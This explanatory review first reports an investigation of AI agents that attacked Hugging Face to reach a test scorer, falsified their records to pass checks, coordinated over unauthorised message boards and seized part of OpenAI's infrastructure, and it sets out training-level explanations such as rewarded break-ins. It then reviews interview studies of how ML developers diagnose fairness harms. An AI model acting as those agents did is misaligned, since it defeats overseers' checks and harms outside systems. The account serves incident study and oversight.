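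To study motives, METR had an AI agent tag the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined the attack, with more than one tag allowed per agent. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. Understanding or reaching the scorer was the main motive for about 60. The investigators did not have time to check these tags in detail, and they note that the first two motives are hard to tell apart, because an agent might want old records to learn how the scorer had graded them.

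OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident somewhat differently. It names attempts to look up solutions as a primary driver, though it also discusses the agents' reasoning about the scorer. The difference matters because removing solutions from the internet would do little to stop agents that already have the answer and are trying to make it look legitimate.

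Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of motive, but the agents' actions support some of the conclusions drawn from it. Agents that put so much work into falsifying their records were evidently preparing for a check. Many also wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but continued anyway. Across all the transcripts, METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one. METR's finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people, as opposed to automatic checks, is weaker because it depends on an AI reader detecting every such attempt.

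None of this explains why the models behaved in this way. How the behaviour arose in training was outside the inquiry's agreed scope.

### OpenAI's own explanation

OpenAI examined training and identified four contributing patterns: cheating to obtain rewards, persisting at tasks that seem impossible, communicating without authorisation, and taking on other agents' goals.

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to use the board. Because agents work longer on tasks they cannot solve, the effects of impossible tasks and larger budgets are hard to separate without varying the two independently.

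OpenAI's full technical report, published the same day, traces the behaviour further back. The company used AI monitors to search the reasoning from past training runs and found that agents probed their surroundings more and more often during one run that contributed to the main model. This sometimes earned them a reward. For example, one agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing it broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant during the run, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI believes this began when models generalised from legitimate training in teamwork.

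OpenAI is cautious about causes, saying for example that the rewards "may have contributed". If they did, probing should rise during training, but it could also rise simply because the model is becoming more capable. Retraining the model without the rewarded break-ins would help distinguish these explanations. OpenAI had also improved its monitors using what it knew about the incident, which makes them good at finding the same behaviour but doesn't help them find a cause that nobody suspected.

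The evidence about the test conditions is better. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model attacks systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get could cut the rate to less than a hundredth of what it was without them. Testing without them therefore made the attacks much more likely, but OpenAI changed both together, so the result does not show which one mattered.

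The timeline also suggests organisational causes. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert linked it to the tests and to a message board, and advised that the run did not need to stop. When agents brought down the shared server on 4 July, the people leading the response did not know about the board. The tests resumed three days later. Acting earlier on any of these signals might have prevented the intrusion, whatever had gone wrong in training.

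### Access for outside investigators

A month before it published its findings, METR had described what a full inquiry into such incidents would require. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal. Investigators should find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned repair would address the cause. The August inquiry had only part of the access this would take:

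| What METR wanted for a full inquiry | What the August inquiry had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts | Nearly all, for the agreed period |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |
| Ablations, for the most thorough inquiries | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

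The terms limited the investigators to seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. That period excluded the first message boards in May and the days after 13 July, when agents took control of part of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published findings and allowed at most thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, apart from the removals it points out.

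Critics object that an inquiry on these terms is not independent. The company under investigation chose the period, agreed to the questions, could edit the result, and can decide whether to invite the same investigators back. Some want investigators to have the same kind of access and editorial freedom as American transport accident investigators, by law if necessary. METR took no payment apart from the free computing. It stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders influenced its judgement during drafting and redaction.

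OpenAI extended the investigators' access when they pointed out gaps. Without the third visit, their findings would have been based on less than a third of the activity and would have missed the falsified transcripts. The evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July is now strong. The critics have a better case about the cause, because reading transcripts cannot replace experiments on the model and its training.

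Some of those experiments may no longer be practical. After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible way to contain a model that had broken into another company, but it also stopped the investigators from rerunning the model in the same situation and changing one condition at a time.

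## What interviews and surveys show about practice

The developers who built a model usually have to work out for themselves why it harms people. METR's investigators, by contrast, had six days inside OpenAI and $400,000 worth of free computing. Balayn and Gadiraju (2025) interviewed 30 developers for *Harmful Impacts of ML* and found no common standard in what they worried about or how they dealt with it. Some developers also had mistaken ideas about harms and how to repair them.

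### Thirty developers and two health datasets

*On developers’ practices for hazard diagnosis in machine learning systems* (Balayn, 2023) gives an earlier and fuller account of the interviews. Each developer thought aloud while working on an invented assignment for a hospital that wanted to predict which patients would return within 30 days. Ten of them also worked on a second, for an insurer that wanted to base its prices on predicted use of medical services.

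Balayn had deliberately put flaws in the data. In the insurer's records, 21 percent of the patients' weights were missing, mostly women's. Developers often delete incomplete records. If half of 1,000 records belonged to women, and so did 180 of the 210 without a weight, deleting those 210 would cut women's share from 50 to 41 percent. Only one of the 30 developers mentioned that the handling of missing values could cause harm, and only one said so about outliers. Some interviews ran out of time, so developers may have known about harms they did not mention. In *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) had already traced failures in high-stakes systems to neglect of data work.

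Several beliefs and proposals could have led developers to the wrong repair:

| Belief or proposal | Developers | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the sensitive trait, such as race | 3 | Other features can reveal it, as region did in the hospital data |
| Data that match the real world always produce a fair model | 9 | Accurate records can reflect past unfairness |
| More fairness always means less accuracy | 9 | If the labels are biased, so is the measured accuracy |
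| Leave small groups out of the data and the model | 5 | Predictions for these groups may get worse |

The second belief would have misled anyone investigating the hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues audited, which produced unfair scores from accurate cost records. Some developers suggested having people decide the cases that the model no longer covers, which would make the last proposal more defensible.

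Developers also disagreed on questions of values, such as whether a model may use a sensitive trait that is related to the outcome. None had a precise criterion for when a harm was small enough to accept.

One developer described a model for allocating poverty benefits in Southern California that rejected Hispanic applicants more often because many of them had trouble with the English application form. An audit of the model could easily have missed this fault. The solution was to offer the form in Spanish, without changing the model.

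*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) also reports confusion about fairness, in a separate set of 26 interviews. A minority of participants confused fairness with accuracy. Half the participants gave examples of fairness problems about the quality, balance or representativeness of data.

### How developers look for a cause

In *Faulty or Ready?*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023) asked 18 practitioners whether a hypothetical model that recognised rooms for blind people was ready for use. The training pictures came from the web, while users would take their own with ordinary cameras. Only two participants worried about this kind of distribution shift. Several others dismissed it because they would try to collect representative data anyway.

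Participants looked for faults in a different order depending on their experience. Experts first tried other network designs and training settings, and examined the image data last. Beginners started with the data, which they understood best, and sometimes assumed that better data would fix every fault. An expert could therefore spend a long time adjusting a network before noticing that the living rooms it mistook for bedrooms all contained a sofa that looked like a bed.

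Most participants tested an explanation by making a repair and checking whether the model improved. This can mislead them. A developer who thinks the model was trained on too few pictures of unusual kitchens might add 500 of them, and accuracy might rise only because the model has more data. Training another copy of the model with 500 pictures of ordinary kitchens instead would show whether the unusual ones mattered. Removing random loans serves the same purpose in the bank's ablation.

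Only three participants proposed tests that did not require retraining. One suspected the model recognised kitchens by the colour white, and suggested covering everything in the picture that wasn't white to see whether the predicted probability rose. DeGrave and colleagues used similar reasoning when they swapped the letters on chest X-rays.

Participants hardly used the diagnostic tools that researchers have developed, apart from saliency maps. They used these maps to check whether a model was relying on irrelevant objects, to judge from the maps' overall shape whether it had learned anything sensible, and to reassure clients. One participant stopped looking at the maps once accuracy reached 99.9 percent. That would be a bad rule for models like the COVID-19 detectors, which did well only on images from familiar sources.

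Explanations can also give false confidence. Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, found that data scientists trusted interpretability tools too much. *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (2021), based on 17 interviews, reports that explanations of models were of limited use. So not knowing about research tools may not be the only reason practitioners neglect them.

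### Obstacles inside companies

Developers may also know what to do but be unable to do it. For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2022), Madaio, Egede and colleagues worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. Seven of the teams attended two workshops, held two to six weeks apart, to plan a disaggregated evaluation of their own product. None of the seven discussed the plan between workshops.

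The teams met several obstacles:

- *No demographic data.* Privacy rules and contracts with customers often prevented teams from recording who belonged to which group. Some considered asking their own colleagues for data, but a product could work well for a company's employees and badly for its users.
- *No contact with affected people.* Teams usually consulted customers and users, and often only for feedback on a product. They had to guess from their own experience which groups might fare badly.
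- *Deadlines.* One manager said the team was under pressure to "ship more faster" and that anything that slowed it down would meet resistance.
- *A preference for easy repairs.* Three of the seven teams considered giving priority to gaps that they could easily close. One participant mentioned British English, although its speakers are unlikely to be the people the product serves worst.

These obstacles mainly affect detection, but a team cannot diagnose a gap it never measured. The obstacles can also determine what counts as an error. On a team that built fraud detection software, one side wanted a strict model, but the team gave in to the business side, which wanted one that flagged fewer clients. The people whose payments the software might wrongly flag had no part in the discussion.

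Responsibility for investigating harms was often unclear. Developers outside the largest companies tended to leave it to users and subject experts, according to *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*. Some of the 30 developers in Balayn's study investigated harms as volunteers, without time set aside for it, and several said that whoever had ordered the model would make the final decision. Cooper and colleagues describe this spreading of responsibility as the problem of "many hands".

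### Whether toolkits widen the search

Fairness toolkits are software libraries that calculate error rates and other measures for each group and offer ways to reduce the gaps between groups. In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) examined how these toolkits affected the same 30 developers. Twenty already knew one of two toolkits, FairLearn or IBM's AIF360. The other ten did the hospital assignment without a toolkit, received a short tutorial, and then did the insurer's assignment with one.

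Before the tutorial, the ten participants did not think about fairness on their own. Afterwards, they discussed whether the model's outputs might be unfair, compared measures and considered possible fixes. A toolkit can therefore lead someone who would otherwise check only overall accuracy to look for other problems too. Experienced users also found toolkits helpful for explaining problems to colleagues who do not write code.

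But the tutorial may not fully explain the result. No comparison group did both assignments without a tutorial, and the interviewers' questions could also have prompted the developers to think about fairness. Several developers said the discussion had helped them more than the toolkit.

Toolkits can also narrow the search for harms. Of the 30 developers, 12 used them uncritically, including 6 of the 10 beginners but only 2 of the 11 most experienced. These 12 calculated every available measure without asking what it meant, or accepted a model once an arbitrarily chosen measure reached a certain value. One developer said that for many companies fairness is "just a small checkbox".

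The researchers found no sign that toolkits made developers more or less likely to consider harms beyond unfair outcomes, such as invasions of privacy in the training data. The narrowing is therefore best documented within fairness, where developers can stop investigating too soon because a model scores well. If the bank used a toolkit to set a separate threshold for the adviser's town, the refusal rates could become equal while the local branch still recorded payments that were two days late as defaults.

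### When the output is text

A bank can compare a credit score with the borrower's repayment record, but a chatbot's answer often has no single correct version to compare it with, so a team has to define a harm before it can count cases. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 people whose job was to define and measure such harms in products based on language models. The interviewees knew of many public tests, but no more than two of them used any one test.

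All 12 participants had rejected public tests that did not suit their product. A test based on casual conversation, for instance, may reveal little about an assistant for office work. Many also doubted that the tests measured what they were supposed to. One had examined a dataset for measuring gender bias in hate-speech detectors and found that many of its examples merely contained words related to gender. Half distrusted public tests because a model might have seen the questions in training. Even sound tests produced scores with no guidance on when a score was cause for concern.

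Five participants said they often gave low priority to measuring harms they did not already see how to reduce. The teams in Madaio and colleagues' workshops had a similar preference, so it is probably not limited to one company or one kind of model. The preference can also reinforce itself, because a team that never measures a harm will not learn enough about it to find a remedy.

Chatbots are also difficult to diagnose because they have more parts that can fail. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025 for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026). Most built products on another company's model, which they could use but not retrain. The practitioners collected plenty of evidence that something was wrong but could not tell whether the fault lay in the instructions to the model, the documents retrieved for it, or the model itself.

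Changing one input at a time can sometimes narrow down the cause. Suppose a company's chatbot gives employees the wrong number of days of parental leave. The team can insert the correct page of the staff handbook by hand and ask again. If the answers become correct, the document search was probably at fault. If they stay wrong, the team can keep the page and change the instructions. The team needs to run each version many times, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time.

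Many teams relied on "vibe checks", in which someone tries the product and judges whether it seems right. Van der Maden and colleagues consider these a necessary adaptation to unpredictable outputs. Some testers' impressions of the sycophantic version of GPT-4o were a better guide than the measurements, which gives this view some support. But teams cannot tell from impressions how often a fault occurs or whether a fix has made it rarer.

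Manual work is also common in large companies. Van der Maden and colleagues cite a study of Microsoft teams, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, which found that 76.6 percent of testing effort was manual and only 36.3 percent of teams had proper evaluation mechanisms.

### How far the findings extend

In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners. They conclude that awareness of harms has grown and companies use more toolkits and guidelines, but many practitioners still lack training and support. Of the studies they reviewed, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and only two included a controlled experiment.

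Interviews are good at revealing obstacles that nobody would find in a model's outputs, such as a contract that forbids collecting demographic data. They are much worse at showing whether a developer's habits lead to the true cause of a harm. The assignments with planted faults come closest to testing this, because the researchers knew what was wrong, but participants mostly described what they would do instead of doing it. A better test would give teams a working model with a planted fault, let them investigate it fully, and compare their diagnosis with the actual fault. Trial and error might work better than it sounds, since an experienced developer's first guess may often be right.

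The interviews also cannot show how common a habit or belief is. Nine of the 30 developers in Balayn's interviews believed that data matching the real world always produce a fair model. Even if the sample had been random, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of all developers who believe this would run from 17 to 48 percent. The sample was not random, and some participants came from online forums for users of fairness toolkits, so the group probably knew more about fairness than most developers. The three publications about these interviews cover the same developers, so they cannot independently confirm one another.

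Other samples may be skewed in the opposite direction. Harvey and colleagues sent 73 unsolicited emails to suitable practitioners and got one interview. Many of the people they approached declined because of confidentiality agreements, and those who took part may have had more trouble than usual with public tests. The evidence is also limited geographically, since about 80 percent of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed included participants from the United States and only nine included anyone from Asia.
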